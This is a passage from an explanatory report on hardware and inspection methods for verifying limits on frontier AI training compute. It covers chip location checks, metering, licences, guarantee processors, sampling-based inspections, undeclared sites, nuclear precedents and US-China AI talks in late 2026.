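The chip industry has publicly opposed the act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called its requirements new, unproven and possibly unworkable. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster has an interest in saying it. But the H100 already has the attestation function that a location check needs, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported in 2025 that researchers had demonstrated the method on H100s. It was therefore fair to call a system covering millions of chips unproven,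 but not to call the basic technique unworkable.

Nvidia has since moved some way towards its critics. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers use to monitor their chips, and it has confirmed that the software can show which country a chip is in. Some overseas cloud providers will now have to use it, and Eastland reports that it can track locations for US government audits. But the requirement doesn't cover every kind of buyer, and smugglers don't have to be cloud providers. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smuggling usually runs through a shell company or distributor that imports chips legally, relabels them and ships them on to China.

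If the act passes with real location checks, it would give the government some of the tools for a wider scheme, such as landmark servers and officials who know how to respond to an unanswered signal. Avellar likewise describes export enforcement as a rehearsal for future AI agreements. The act would still cover only exported chips, and would not help a regulator learn about training inside the United States.

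### Metering and licences

A meter on the chip would count the operations it performs and sign the total. A regulator could then check a developer's reported compute against that total. The cheapest approach would use counters that the H100 already has for operations, memory use and data transfer. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia made the counters for debugging and an owner can access them through the firmware.

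James Petrie has proposed a mechanism that is harder to bypass, with up to 10,000 small security blocks scattered across a chip, each using fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors is too few once designers add protection against physical attacks, and nobody has built a prototype.

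Metering would help only partly with a split run. For the developer that rented 36,700 H100s from four providers for 90 days, each chip's meter would show about 2.7 × 10^21 operations, and the counts would total 10^26. But one chip's count doesn't show that it worked with the others, so the regulator would still have to find out which chips belonged to the same run. O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat cluster configuration as something chips should report separately. They also expect decentralized training to make this harder, because a regulator would need to know how many separate clusters took part.

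An expiring licence avoids some of this difficulty, since every chip needs one wherever it is. In rough outline, the chip in Petrie's design generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer. The issuer signs the number, and the chip checks the signature with a public key wired into its circuits and then refills its allowance. Because the number changes each time, the owner can't reuse an old licence. In another version, from the research organisation RAND, a chip without a valid licence slows to 1 percent of its normal speed. Intel has already sold processors with features that customers unlock later for a fee.

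Suppose each licence covers 10^21 FLOP. An H100 at 35 percent of its peak speed would use one up in about 33 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 100,000 licences, even if the developer spread the chips over a hundred sites or four cloud providers. O'Gara and colleagues similarly think that decentralized training would affect licences and location checks less than other mechanisms. However, the issuer would have the same trouble with shell companies as a cloud provider does, and could not tell from the number of licences whether the chips were training a model or answering customers.

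Licences raise a bigger political problem than metering because whoever issues them can switch off other people's computers. For most chips, the issuer would probably be an American company or the American government. Importing countries are unlikely to accept this. Even the IAEA has no power to shut down a reactor remotely. Petrie and his co-authors suggest requiring several governments to approve certain decisions jointly. Ansari rates shared control as speculative, since nobody has worked out who would hold the keys or what would happen if one government failed to respond. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced chips, according to Infobae. The bill would probably face much stronger opposition than the Chip Security Act.

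### Limits on links between chips

One alternative to counting operations is for chipmakers to stop people from combining chips into large clusters. One proposal would put chips into fixed groups, called pods, with fast connections inside the pod and less than 1 gigabyte per second to anything outside it. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. Chips would check one another's identity before exchanging data and connect only to as many others as a regulator allows. Engineers might enforce the cap by encrypting the traffic between chips and issuing keys only for permitted connections. The H100 has the hardware to encrypt its connection to the main processor, but would probably need additional hardware to encrypt its fast links to other chips.

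Better training methods have made the proposed bandwidth limit much less useful. In the Covenant-72B run, an uncompressed update to the model's 72 billion parameters would have taken about 288 gigabytes, but each contributor compressed it to about 2 gigabytes. Even if the limit applied to a whole pod, sending one update would take two seconds, and receiving updates from 19 other contributors would take under 40. Each round of training lasted about 20 minutes, so a limit that would severely slow an ordinary cluster would barely slow this kind of run.

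The limit would still make it harder for developers to train the largest models, and regulators could tighten it. A tighter limit would also hurt scientists who run large simulations, and Ansari found no study of which speed would stop frontier training without hindering those simulations.

### The FlexHEG guarantee processor

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, combines several of these functions. A second processor, the guarantee processor, would sit with the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure, monitor all instructions and data going in and out, and keep signed records. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and might permanently disable the chip. Petrie and his co-authors recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor, so that rival governments could check them for back doors.

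An owner could use on-chip records to prove that no undeclared training run took place, if the records account for every operation the chips performed. This would help with the case of the company that diverts 10,000 chips to a private project, since those operations would have to appear in the records in some form. It could also help with state-run training if the state had agreed to use the chips. It is less clear whether the records would distinguish work on one difficult research problem from serving a thousand ordinary customers, and Ansari notes that the framework is at an early design stage.

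A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of small blocks, but an attacker who breaches it gets past all the protection. All the chip's traffic also has to pass through the guarantee processor, and no published work shows how much this would slow the chip. Petrie and his co-authors are confident that some version is feasible, but they acknowledge that early ones may have to compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years. They also consider a device that checks compliance fully automatically unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

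### When the owner has the chip

All these mechanisms have to work even when the party they are meant to constrain has possession of the chips. Ansari sorts possible attackers by their resources. A company that wants to avoid a fee or a report would mostly try software attacks, such as altering firmware, and existing protections can stop much of that. A well-funded private group could also attack the hardware of selected chips. A state has laboratories that can take a chip apart and change its circuits.

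Ansari replies that attacks on individual chips don't scale, because even a state would find it impractical to modify tens of thousands of chips by hand. This is a good argument for location checks and licences, where every chip has its own key. It is weaker for limits on links, because a few compromised devices could carry the compressed updates between otherwise isolated pods, as O'Gara and colleagues explain. It also doesn't apply to a software flaw that works on every chip of the same model, or to a back door inserted during design or manufacture. Ansari considers the back door the more serious danger from states.

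Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access may be able to extract a chip's cryptographic key, which would undermine a check that relies on it. They propose recognising a chip by measurable characteristics of its hardware instead, and their method correctly identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests. It is not yet known whether it would work on hundreds of thousands of chips or after years of wear. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording a cluster's traffic with devices on the cables outside it, which avoids having to trust the chips at all.

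Ansari argues for hardware that shows signs of tampering, since nobody expects to make chips that a state can't break. Cheating would cost firms more than complying, and a state that attacked its own chips would leave evidence. Someone would have to inspect a sample of the chips, as in Shavit's scheme.

### Readiness and time

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-related mechanisms, including ordinary tools such as cloud records and export controls, and compared their readiness with what different kinds of regulation need. Ansari concluded that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. On-chip metering, proof of how a developer trained a model, guarantee processors and built-in off-switches all require R&D. The available tools mostly monitor cooperative companies or restrict sales.

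Physical inspection and some controls on chip factories and their machines are exceptions. Ansari thinks a treaty would need them, and governments could begin them now. The mismatch is therefore mostly a problem for treaties that rely on chips to report on themselves. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, not a formal survey of engineers, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have secret projects that are further along.

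CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If a company started in January 2027, the chips would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Concentrated chip manufacturing makes it possible to impose such mechanisms, but Ansari expects that concentration to weaken by about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. On the pessimistic view, even the fastest schedule would only just make the chips widespread in time. Location checks are an exception to this schedule because they can use functions that chips already have.

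On-chip mechanisms would arrive late if AI systems take over most AI research before 2030, as some forecasters expect. The first chips with meters or guarantee processors would then leave the factory at about the time governments most needed them, and nearly all the chips in use would be older. If automated research is decades away, as other forecasters expect, there is enough time to develop the mechanisms properly. Governments don't know which forecasts are right, and a delay would do more harm if the early ones are.

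Even without automated research, the compute needed for a capability could fall by a factor of about 420 by mid-2032, assuming it falls threefold a year, the slowest of the estimates of algorithmic progress. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take 2.4 × 10^23, about half of what Covenant-72B used. Roughly 80 H100s could provide that in 100 days, and few proposals would monitor a group of chips that small. Five and a half years is a long time to extend a trend, but on-chip mechanisms should probably be judged by whether they could govern the frontier of the 2030s, because they will come too late for today's.

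### Chips outside the scheme

Chips that people already own won't have the new functions, and about one in 600 of those chips would be enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. Their share of the world's compute will shrink, but for years there will be enough of them for many runs of that size.

Software updates could add location checks to some chips already in use, but only if the owner installs them, which smugglers won't do. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute and enough for twenty of those runs at once. The low end is based on indictments and investigative reporting, while the higher figures include an allowance for undetected smuggling. In October 2026 Nvidia called the diversion of controlled American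 products insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with even the lowest figure.

Chips from a manufacturer outside the scheme are a more lasting problem. Huawei has no reason to build in a function that reports to Washington. FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the Chip Security Act, quotes former US official Chris McGuire as saying that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and may be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. That gap makes Chinese chips expensive to use but doesn't rule out a large training run at a site like Horinger. Strict rules could also make the problem worse. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly harsh export controls speed up a rival's chip industry, and buyers who dislike licences or tracking would have another reason to look for a different supplier. For the scheme to cover Chinese chips, China would have to agree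 to build equivalent functions into them, and foreign experts would have to be able to check that it had.

Models that need few chips may be the hardest to deal with, because the scheme could miss them even if it worked perfectly. Regulators could lower the threshold at which metering triggers a duty, but a laboratory with 80 chips would then face the same checks as a company with 80,000. Ansari cites a study warning that a threshold low enough to catch small, dangerous models would disrupt a lot of ordinary academic and business work.

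## What international inspection would add

On-chip mechanisms will take years to spread, but governments could start inspecting the chips already in service. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in each data center and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Because the host government has to let inspectors in, inspection is mostly useful for checking whether states comply with agreements they have signed.

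Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any compute sufficient to break an agreement must be under control. Inspectors must therefore keep monitored chips from forbidden use, bring new chips under monitoring, and find undeclared chips. Failing at any one of these tasks can ruin the scheme, because a cheat needs only one source of compute. Most proposals concentrate on chips already under monitoring. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven would put inspectors in data centers but only three would inspect chip factories.

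### Checking what declared chips have done

Inspectors who find 10,000 chips where the owner said they would be still don't know what the chips have been computing. Shavit's scheme would let them check, using the fingerprints of the model weights that chips record as they work and the developer's own record of the training. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights. Changing any weight changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the weights. The training record contains the software, the settings, the data and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Suppose a company declares that it used the chips to train a language model for three months. The check would then go roughly like this:

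1. Inspectors choose some chips at random and collect their fingerprints. The company has to match each fingerprint to a moment in a declared training run.
2. Inspectors choose some stretches of the training record at random and re-run them. They load the weights saved at the start of a stretch, train on the same data, and check that they end up with the weights saved at the end.

Inspectors can match fingerprints to catch a company that ran something it didn't declare. If the company invented a harmless training record to explain the fingerprints, inspectors can catch that by re-running the recorded training.

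Re-running a training job rarely reproduces the saved weights exactly, because chips round numbers and add them up in slightly different orders. Inspectors would have to accept small differences, and a cheater could look for code or data that pass the check while doing something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and colleagues, lists tests for such tricks as an unsolved research problem.

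Re-running parts of a training run to check its record takes fairly little compute. Suppose a company divides the record of a 10^26 FLOP run into 10,000 equal stretches and falsifies 5 percent of them. Re-running 60 random stretches would catch a false one with about 95 percent probability. That takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 660 H100s for a month at 35 percent of peak speed. Finding a site for the re-runs is harder. The developer's weights and data have to be on the site's machines, so both governments must be confident that it won't leak them. Scher and Thiergart call this requirement "a tall order".

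### How many chips to sample

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the declared chips did forbidden work, and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the chips did forbidden work, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. The required sample depends on that fraction and hardly at all on the total number of chips, so 300 are enough whether a country has 100,000 or five million. A smaller forbidden run uses a smaller fraction of the chips, so finding it takes more sampling. The table assumes a country with one million declared H100s.

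| Forbidden run, finished in 100 days | Chips used | Share of the total | Sample for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 33,000 | 3.3% | 90 |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,300 | 0.33% | 900 |
| 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 80 | 0.008% | 37,000 |

The formula also assumes that inspectors will detect the forbidden run whenever they sample a chip used for it. A careful cheat would give its chips ordinary work most of the time. If 1 percent of the chips spent a tenth of their time on the forbidden run, and inspectors checked one random fingerprint from each sampled chip, they would need to sample about 3,000 chips for the same chance of detection. Checking ten fingerprints on each of 300 chips would be less work but would lower the chance to 86 percent.

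Sampling works only for declared chips. If a government did the forbidden work on 10,000 chips in an undeclared facility, inspectors could examine all one million chips on its list and find nothing wrong.

### Six layers of evidence

Shavit's fingerprints come from the chips, so inspectors have to trust chips that the other side may have designed or altered. Baker and colleagues want several sources of evidence that don't all fail together. They describe six layers and think each could eventually verify compliance on its own.

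| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side distrusts |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place | Inspectors need a trusted cluster to analyse the readings |
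| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

With fairly little preparation, governments could start on the layers that rely on people. States could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The layers are also less independent than the table suggests. A state that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and probably makes it harder for foreign agencies to recruit informants.

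Inspectors could add some taps and sensors to chips already in service, which is a big advantage over new chip functions. A 2026 proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would put recording devices on the cables that carry prompts and training data into a cluster and answers and finished models out. If inspectors have a fingerprint of all this traffic, the owner can't later change its account of what was sent or received. Inspectors could pick some answers at random and rerun their prompts on the declared model. If the owner had secretly used a stronger model instead, the answers wouldn't match.

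Language models often give different answers to the same prompt because the software picks words partly at random, so the owner would have to record the random choices along with the prompts. Baker and colleagues' plans include ways to control this variation. Recording traffic at the boundary would also miss a model that was trained inside a cluster but not yet used or moved. To find one, inspectors would have to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips could have done, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting.

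Suppose a data center has 100,000 H100s, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can account for 95 percent of them using re-run samples and power readings. The remaining 3.6 million chip-hours are enough for about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP, an American-style threshold, would therefore take 22 months, which is fairly reassuring. But MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the owner could finish one with about a week's worth of the unexplained chip-hours. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for almost 99 percent of each month's chip-hours, and even then the owner could spread the run over several months.

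Inspectors could also enforce limits on the links between groups of chips, which requires no access to code. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips. These could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data, but they would struggle to join a larger training run. If each chip writes 500 tokens per second, 128 chips produce roughly a quarter of a megabyte of text per second. A limit of one megabyte per second, a thousandth of the one proposed for pods, would leave room for this text and for the users' questions. At that speed, sending one of Covenant-72B's compressed updates would take over half an hour, and receiving the 19 others would take more than ten hours. However, such a strict limit would also rule out services that handle video, and developers could partly get around it by training longer between exchanges.

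When none of these methods gives enough assurance, inspectors can have the owner switch the chips off and then check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a reliable last resort, provided that every chip is in a monitored facility. It is reliable partly because no one has to understand what the chips were doing, but the owner of a $30 billion data center would object strongly to shutting it down.

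### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to bring under monitoring than old ones because they pass through so few companies. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins an AI processor to its memory. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three producers of the high-bandwidth memory these chips use: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Inspectors could follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. Governments would normally refuse to let chips or chip-making machines leave the scheme, and Scher and colleagues propose halting production at any factory inspectors couldn't monitor.

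Inspectors could use memory sales to check the reported number of AI chips. Suppose each chip needs eight stacks of memory, memory companies report selling 8.4 million stacks, and packaging plants report finishing one million chips. That leaves 400,000 stacks unaccounted for, enough for 50,000 chips. Some will be defective or in a warehouse, but inspectors would know how many to ask about. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare the uranium that enters a plant with the material that comes out.

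Inspectors can still track chips effectively when a violation needs only hundreds of them, because they follow each chip separately. However, that few chips would be easier to steal in transit. A secret factory is not yet a serious worry, because a plant that makes frontier chips is too large and complex to build unnoticed. Simpler chips might eventually be good enough for a violation, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even a factory for those would be easier to find than a data center full of them.

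Politics is a bigger obstacle to international inspection than counting chips. The most important factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so Washington and Beijing would have to agree on who could send inspectors there and under whose authority. China is also building its own chip industry, and only Beijing can open those factories to inspectors. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including against theft and smuggling (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) explains that "SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's name for AI). Japan and South Korea signed, but Taiwan and the Netherlands, home of ASML, are not among the nine. China objected to closed and exclusive groupings. The declaration might help Washington track chips among friendly countries,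 but it would be a poor starting point for a system in which Chinese inspectors also count them.

Factory monitoring does not cover chips that have already left the factory. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centers overseas and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The forecast predates the new American export rule. To find out how much compute China could use, inspectors would therefore have to visit Malaysia and its neighbours as well as China.

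### Looking for undeclared sites

Most existing chips would enter the scheme when a country joined and declared them. If factory monitoring then kept new chips from reaching hidden sites, inspectors would need to search only for older ones, such as the million or so H100-equivalents that investigators may be unable to trace. These older chips would be most useful to a violator in the agreement's first years, before they wore out.

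Satellites start to miss data centers below about 10 megawatts, and other remote methods also have limits. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures but need permission to fly over the country. Getting electricity records requires the utility's help, and an owner can generate its own power. Monitoring internet traffic reveals little, because a training run's heavy traffic stays inside the building and the owner can disconnect the cluster from the internet. Sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors could help confirm a suspected underground site, but someone has to place them close by, so they are no use for searching a country.

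Six of the eight proposals therefore include challenge inspections, in which one government names a suspicious site and the host has to admit inspectors at short notice. The inspectors would look for AI chips, count any they found, and ask what the power supply was for. The notice has to be short because chips are easy to move. Ten thousand H100s fit in 1,250 servers, which a well-organised crew could put on trucks in a few days. The cooling plant and heavy electrical equipment would be harder to remove, but they show only that the building could have held a data center.

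Inspectors also need to know where to go. Suppose an agreement allows 20 challenge inspections a year and one hidden site looks from outside like 1,000 other buildings. Random inspections would have a 2 percent chance of finding it each year. If the site is small enough to resemble 20,000 other buildings, the chance is 0.1 percent. As models need fewer chips, hidden sites can be smaller, which leaves inspectors with more buildings to check and fewer signs to tell them apart. The search for undeclared sites is therefore the first of the three tasks to fail.

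Tips improve these odds more than extra visits do. The sampling formula can give a rough estimate of what whistleblowers could add. If 300 people know about a secret project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is 95 percent. With 30 people, it is 26 percent. The 1 percent is illustrative, and people's decisions aren't independent, because a security service that scares one engineer also scares the others. Still, a small project is probably much safer from informants, as well as from satellites.

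Intelligence agencies can search without the host's permission and pass what they find to inspectors. However, sharing a photograph or an intercepted message may reveal how the agency got it, and the accused government can call the evidence a fabrication. The agency might also be wrong, as American claims about Iraqi weapons were in 2003. A right to request challenge inspections would help because it would give the accused government a chance to clear itself and the accuser a reason to be careful.

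### What nuclear inspectors missed

Nuclear inspectors have had the same difficulty with undeclared sites. Routine checks on declared material did not uncover Iraq's secret weapons programme, Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, or a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a reactor. Before 1991, the IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported nothing seriously wrong. After the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq's secret programme was large and had been run partly at a site they had been visiting. An exiled opposition group revealed the Natanz plant in 2002, and Israel bombed the Syrian building in 2007.

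International inspections can produce clues even when a state limits access. In 1992 the IAEA's samples from North Korea didn't match what the government had said about its plutonium. The agency asked to visit two undeclared sites, using American satellite images as part of its case. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never got the visit they wanted, but other governments learned a good deal from the refusal. Baker and colleagues argue that with AI, too, governments could presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

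After Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program came to light, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it, including the right to take environmental samples outside declared sites. Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that a cloth swab can pick up years later. Training a model leaves no comparable trace, and the chips can return to ordinary work the next day, so AI inspectors who arrived late would depend on logs, records and interviews. An AI inspectorate might do better than the IAEA at tracking new supplies, because nearly all frontier AI chips come from a few factories, whereas many countries mine uranium. It might do worse at finding a secret site that already has the chips it needs.

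### Secrecy, sovereignty and intrusion

The United States would have to let Chinese inspectors into the buildings where American companies keep their most valuable models, and China would have to do the same for American inspectors. Inspectors might steal weights or learn how the other side trains. This risk is small if they only count chips and larger if they check what the chips did. Baker and colleagues propose keeping sensitive material inside computers that both sides have vetted, so that inspectors would learn only whether a workload passed a test. Scher and Thiergart point out that some Nvidia chips can already be restricted to running code that both parties have approved, while hiding the data from each of them, but they doubt that today's chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state. For now, the practical compromise is probably to have inspectors count chips, check cables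 and guard doors, which would provide weaker assurance at much less risk to secrets.

Some governments object to foreign inspectors on principle. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Koopmanschap and Barten leave sovereignty and legal disputes out of their analysis but warn that these may stop a scheme before any technical limit does. A direct agreement between two states would avoid an international regulator, and the United States has accepted foreign inspectors on those terms before, under the START treaties that Shavit cites.

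Baker and colleagues also suggest that both sides might gain. If American officials could verify how Chinese customers used exported chips, they could replace broad bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. That offer was probably more attractive to China a few years ago. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could already buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

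Inspection also affects companies and researchers who have done nothing wrong. Someone who can see what every large computer is doing could misuse the information, and someone who can switch the computers off has even more power. Baker and colleagues would check only computing jobs that use thousands of chips for months, which would leave universities and small firms alone, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. MIRI's draft treaty would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which is far more intrusive but covers models that need little compute. Any limit involves this tradeoff between intrusiveness and coverage, and the tradeoff gets worse each year that a given capability takes less compute to train.

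Staying ahead, which some American officials might prefer to international inspection, may not be enough. Huawei's campus at Horinger could probably complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a few months, and Chinese companies have matched some American models within months using less compute. Scher and Thiergart accept that international agreement may be unnecessary in the short term if strict export controls and very good security keep frontier development inside the United States, where domestic law applies. Export controls can also make inspection easier, because fewer governments have to agree when compute is concentrated in a few countries. On November 20, Trump said he would not let American companies build data centers abroad (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). If he enforced that, inspectors would need to enter fewer countries.

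### US-China talks at the end of 2026

Public accounts of US-China talks on AI don't mention inspections or any other way of verifying how each side uses its chips. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Before they met again, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Sharing test methods would help each government examine its own companies' models but wouldn't let it check the other country's.

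The incident channel wasn't working by mid-November. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that communication still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, said the real questions were what would count as an incident and who would staff each end. Such a channel could later help inspectors, because a government that received a worrying satellite image would have someone to ask about it.

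Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither government announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Trump said the next day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not explain what they would cover or when negotiations would start. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This promise would be especially hard to verify, because counting chips would not show whether an officer approved a strike, and no government is likely to let a rival inspect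 its command systems.

The US and Chinese armed forces have more practice at this sort of cooperation. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that they held talks in November on crisis communications in Washington and on unsafe encounters in Shanghai. It also reports that they are working slowly on a memorandum to prevent accidents. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who said an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

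Researchers have gone further than the governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Chinese and Western researchers published on November 24, examines how the two countries could turn their goals for AI into specific claims that inspectors could check. It covers verification through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and discusses what to consider when developing verification tools that both sides trust. Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing, and work with officials and industry.
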